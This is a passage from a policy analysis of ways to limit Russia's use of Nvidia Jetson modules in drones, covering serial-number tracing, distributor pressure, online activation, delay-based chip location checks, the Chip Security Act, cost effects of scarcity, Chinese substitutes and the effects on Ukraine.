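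Tracing begins only after Russia has used the weapon, and tracing a second-hand module may identify only its first owner. But it places almost no burden on honest customers, and it would help show whether Russia buys its modules new or second-hand. Tracing is the best place to start because the answer determines whether stricter checks on new sales could achieve much.

### Pressure on distributors

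Tracing a serial number does little unless the seller faces consequences. Nvidia could stop supplying a distributor that keeps appearing in the records, or demand records of its sales to resellers. Avellar and Grunewald name only a few major distributors of Nvidia's AI chips, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow, which also lists Jetsons. Companies of this size have far more to lose from a dispute with Nvidia than they could earn from selling a few thousand small computers.

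However, these distributors mostly sell to resellers, which are much smaller and more numerous, so Nvidia would have to make the distributors pass its conditions on. A reseller that loses one supplier can try another or reopen under a new name. A worried distributor might also refuse all new customers in Turkey or Serbia, which would hurt schools there more than smugglers.

Employees often know about illegal sales that don't show up in sales records. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people who report illegal chip exports between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The six fines for exports to Russia since January 2025 averaged about $930,000. A fine of that size would bring a reward of between $93,000 and $280,000, which could tempt a salesperson at a small reseller to report illegal exports.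 But the bill's sponsors had advanced chips and China in mind, and it is unclear whether reports about Jetson modules would qualify.

### Online activation

Nvidia could also sell modules that do not work until they have connected to its servers once, as some phones do. The company would learn roughly where each module first went online and could refuse to activate one in Russia. If Ukraine later found the module in a drone, the activation record would give investigators another lead.

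A smuggler could get round this by switching the modules on in China or Turkey before sending them to Russia. Used modules would already be active, and the many Jetsons already on the market would have no such lock.

Nvidia could close part of this gap by requiring modules to reconnect every month. But robots on farms and in mines may be offline for longer than that, and would stop working even though they have nothing to do with the war. Russian engineers might also find a way to remove the lock, since they have physical access to the module and as much time as they need.

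The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use a security mechanism in data-centre chips to disrupt or disable them. A monthly remote lock on Jetsons would carry a similar risk. Nvidia says its chips contain no "kill switches" and argues against adding them, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

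### How a location check works

For data-centre chips, researchers have proposed a check that does not disable anything. It cannot rely on GPS, because satellite signals often fail to get through the walls of a data centre and smugglers can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Instead, it measures how quickly the chip replies to a message:

1. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message.
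2. The chip replies and proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it.
3. The server measures the delay between its message and the reply.
4. From the delay, it calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step works because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, internet messages travel at about two-thirds of that speed, or 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Malaysia gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the message and reply together have travelled at most 800 kilometres. The chip is therefore at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China.

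The chip may be much closer than that, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to prepare its reply. One server can therefore only place the chip somewhere within a circle around itself. With several servers, the chip must be where their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how software can then find the most likely location.

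A smuggler can easily delay a chip's reply, but this makes the chip look further away. To make it look closer, the smuggler might use private high-speed lines, take control of a landmark server, or extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near the server. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider key extraction possible for anyone with physical access to the chip. They propose identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware rather than by a key, which worked in small tests.

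Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from Grunewald's institute, IAPS, also found delay-based checks the most promising of the methods it compared. Researchers have tested a basic version on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. The company has acknowledged that it can estimate a data-centre processor's location from the delay in its messages, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

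### Why the check does not suit a drone

Server costs would not rule out a similar check for Jetsons. Spread over 500,000 modules a year, they would come to $5 to $25 per module, though that many modules might need more servers.

The check is hard to apply to drones because it needs a reply. A data-centre chip normally stays connected to a network for as long as it works, but a drone's module may never go online, because engineers can load its maps and software by cable in a workshop. In flight, a drone that sends no radio signals, like those over Zaporizhzhia, cannot reply either.

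A Jetson's failure to reply is also much less informative than a data-centre chip's. If a thousand chips in a data centre stop replying, the owner has something to explain. A Jetson may be unresponsive because it is in a weapon, or because it is in a drawer or in a tractor with no reception. Nvidia would have a huge number of unresponsive modules and no way to tell which were in Russia.

Avellar and Grunewald note that the method cannot detect data-centre chips in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone installs them and connects them to a network. A Jetson bound for a drone may never be connected to one. The check might catch a Russian engineer who carelessly downloads an update from an office in St Petersburg, but engineers could avoid it by keeping the module offline.

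### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks or something similar for data-centre chips. The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties, including Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster, introduced a version in the House. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, later proposed adding it to the annual defence bill on these terms:

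- The Commerce Department would report to Congress within 210 days of the Act becoming law, propose rules within 270 days and issue final rules within a year.
- Chips sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. This could be a location check, regular inspections, or regular statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips.
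- Commerce could keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and require companies to supply the information.
- The Act would not direct Commerce to require kill switches, locks that limit where a chip works, or physical changes to the hardware.
- Commerce could waive the requirements under certain conditions, for example if they placed an undue burden on American companies and foreign chips outside the rules were already plentiful.

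The amendment would not cover the Jetson. It applies to products under certain export control classification numbers, and the Jetson's number is not among them. It also excludes products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, and Nvidia sells the Jetson for robots, cameras and drones. Russia would count as a "destination of concern" because it is under a US arms embargo. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as first introduced by Huizenga and others, also used classification numbers for advanced chips and computers.

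By November 2026 the Act was in the Senate's version of the defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott became the last congressional leader to agree to include it in the final version. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the negotiations had changed the Act very little. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law. The final text could differ from Huizenga's amendment, but extending it to small computers for robots would be more than a minor change.

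Before Huang's hearing that day, Warren said one aim of the legislation was that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". A rule that broad would cover the Jetson, but the Act is much narrower.

If Congress extended the Act to the Jetson, the location check would probably be the least useful part. Regular inspections could cover distributors' stock, and Commerce's record of chips and users could serve as the register investigators need to trace modules. Chip and technology trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in July 2025, when the proposal covered only advanced chips. Their objection would be stronger for the Jetson, because its price leaves little room for extra costs.

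### What scarcity would cost Russia

Controls that fail to stop the modules may still raise their price. How much this matters depends on the price of the weapon. Suppose, using round figures rather than published prices, a small drone such as the Molniya costs $1,000 without its module and a larger one such as the Shahed costs $50,000.

| Price of the module | Total for the small drone | Total for the large drone |
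|---|---|---|
| $249 | $1,249 | $50,249 |
| $498 (double) | $1,498 (+20%) | $50,498 (+0.5%) |
| $1,245 (five times) | $2,245 (+80%) | $51,245 (+2%) |

With the money for 1,000 small drones at the original price, Russia could buy 834 if the module's price doubled and 556 if it rose fivefold. For the large drone, the 1,000 would fall only to 995 and 981. The exact price of a larger weapon matters little here, because even a fivefold rise in the price of a $249 module adds less than 10% to the cost of any drone above about $10,000.

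Russia would also compare the price with what the module achieves. If a small drone without a module costs $1,000, adding one at $249 is worthwhile if it increases hits by more than 25%. At $1,245, the module would have to more than double hits. Russia might then go back to human pilots for many of its cheapest drones, at least where jamming is weak. For the large drone, a 2.5% increase would justify even the higher price, so scarcity alone would hardly discourage Russia from using Jetsons in Shaheds or cruise missiles.

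If the price rose fivefold from $249, 18,000 modules a year would cost Russia about $18 million more, a modest sum for a country at war. Russia probably pays more than $249 already because smugglers charge fees.

This sum leaves out delay and unreliable supply, which may matter more than price. A factory that makes 1,500 V2Us a month and has no spare modules would have 3,000 unfinished drones after a two-month gap in deliveries. When deliveries resumed, it might get a different model or a batch with faulty modules, and its engineers would have to test the drone again. Russia could protect itself by stockpiling modules, but a large order is easier to notice. Controls that interrupt deliveries without warning could therefore harm production more than the table suggests.

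### Whether Russia could use other chips

A higher price would also give Russia a reason to look for another computer. Chinese companies such as Rockchip sell small boards with AI processors, and the V2U's builders already buy most of its parts in China. In a Tom's Hardware article about the S-71M, Shilov argued that developers have already trained the software and can easily buy hardware to run it.

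Russian weapons suggest that a slower chip would often be good enough. The Lancet used the older Jetson TX2, and the module in the Shahed MS001 is less than half as fast as the one in the S-71M. If a drone can manage with a slower Jetson, its designers could perhaps accept a slower Chinese chip too. A slower chip would process fewer pictures each second or need simpler software, which might miss a small or partly hidden target. This would matter less against a propane tank than against a moving vehicle.

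The software is harder to replace than the board. Programs for the Jetson often rely on CUDA, Nvidia's own system for programming its processors. Engineers would have to convert the recognition software, connect the camera to the new board and test everything in flight, though they would not have to retrain the software from scratch. If this work cost $2 million, which is only an assumption, it would add about $111 to each of 18,000 drones. That is less than the $249 that doubling the module's price would add, so switching would save Russia money within a year. The cost of switching would also be largely a one-off, while Russia would pay the higher price for every module.

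In a statement quoted in *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*, HUR said two years of its database showed that Russia could not fully replace foreign high-tech parts with domestic ones. This is a good reason to doubt that Russia could make its own substitute for the modules, but it does not rule out a Chinese one.

Russia's continued use of Jetsons suggests that they are convenient, but not that Russia needs them. As long as the modules are easy to get, engineers have little reason to spend months switching to another board. Tighter controls would probably give Ukraine some time and leave Russia with somewhat worse drones, but the benefit would shrink once the software for the replacement board worked.

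### Students, robot makers and Ukraine

Tighter controls have to help Ukraine enough to justify the trouble they cause everyone else who buys a Jetson. The Japanese manufacturer Musashi, for example, trained a Jetson to find defects in gearboxes, according to Mint. A company like this could cope with a check on its business every few years, but a student would have more difficulty with a module that cost five times as much. Shortages raise the price for everybody, whereas a serial-number search affects only the sellers it leads to.

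Another worry, which Transformer describes, is that foreign buyers will see American chips with tracking as suspect and turn to Chinese competitors such as Huawei. The risk may be greater for the Jetson than for data-centre chips, where Nvidia has a large lead in performance, because many simple robots do not need the fastest module. If buyers switched, Nvidia would lose sales and Chinese boards would become cheaper and better supported, including for Russian drone makers.

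Badly designed controls could do Ukraine a lot of harm. Its attack drones also navigate by camera, and it has tested some that choose their own targets, so it needs small onboard computers for the same tasks as Russia. It is unclear how many of these computers are Jetsons. Ukraine's cheap drones have the same cost constraints as the Molniya, and a general shortage could leave Ukraine short of as many drones as Russia, or more if Russia found a substitute first.

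Governments could avoid some of this by giving Ukrainian manufacturers priority. Ukraine's defence ministry could vouch for a workshop that wants 500 modules, and distributors could then supply it without the usual checks. Russian buyers could not openly ask for such help. However, Russian intelligence could use a list of approved workshops to choose missile targets.

A lock based on location would be the worst option for Ukraine. Both armies fly drones over the same ground, and Ukraine sends its own into Russia and occupied Crimea. A module that stopped working in those areas would fail in Ukrainian drones too, while Russian engineers looked for a way to remove the lock. Tracing recovered modules avoids this risk because it doesn't raise the price of a Jetson or change how it works.
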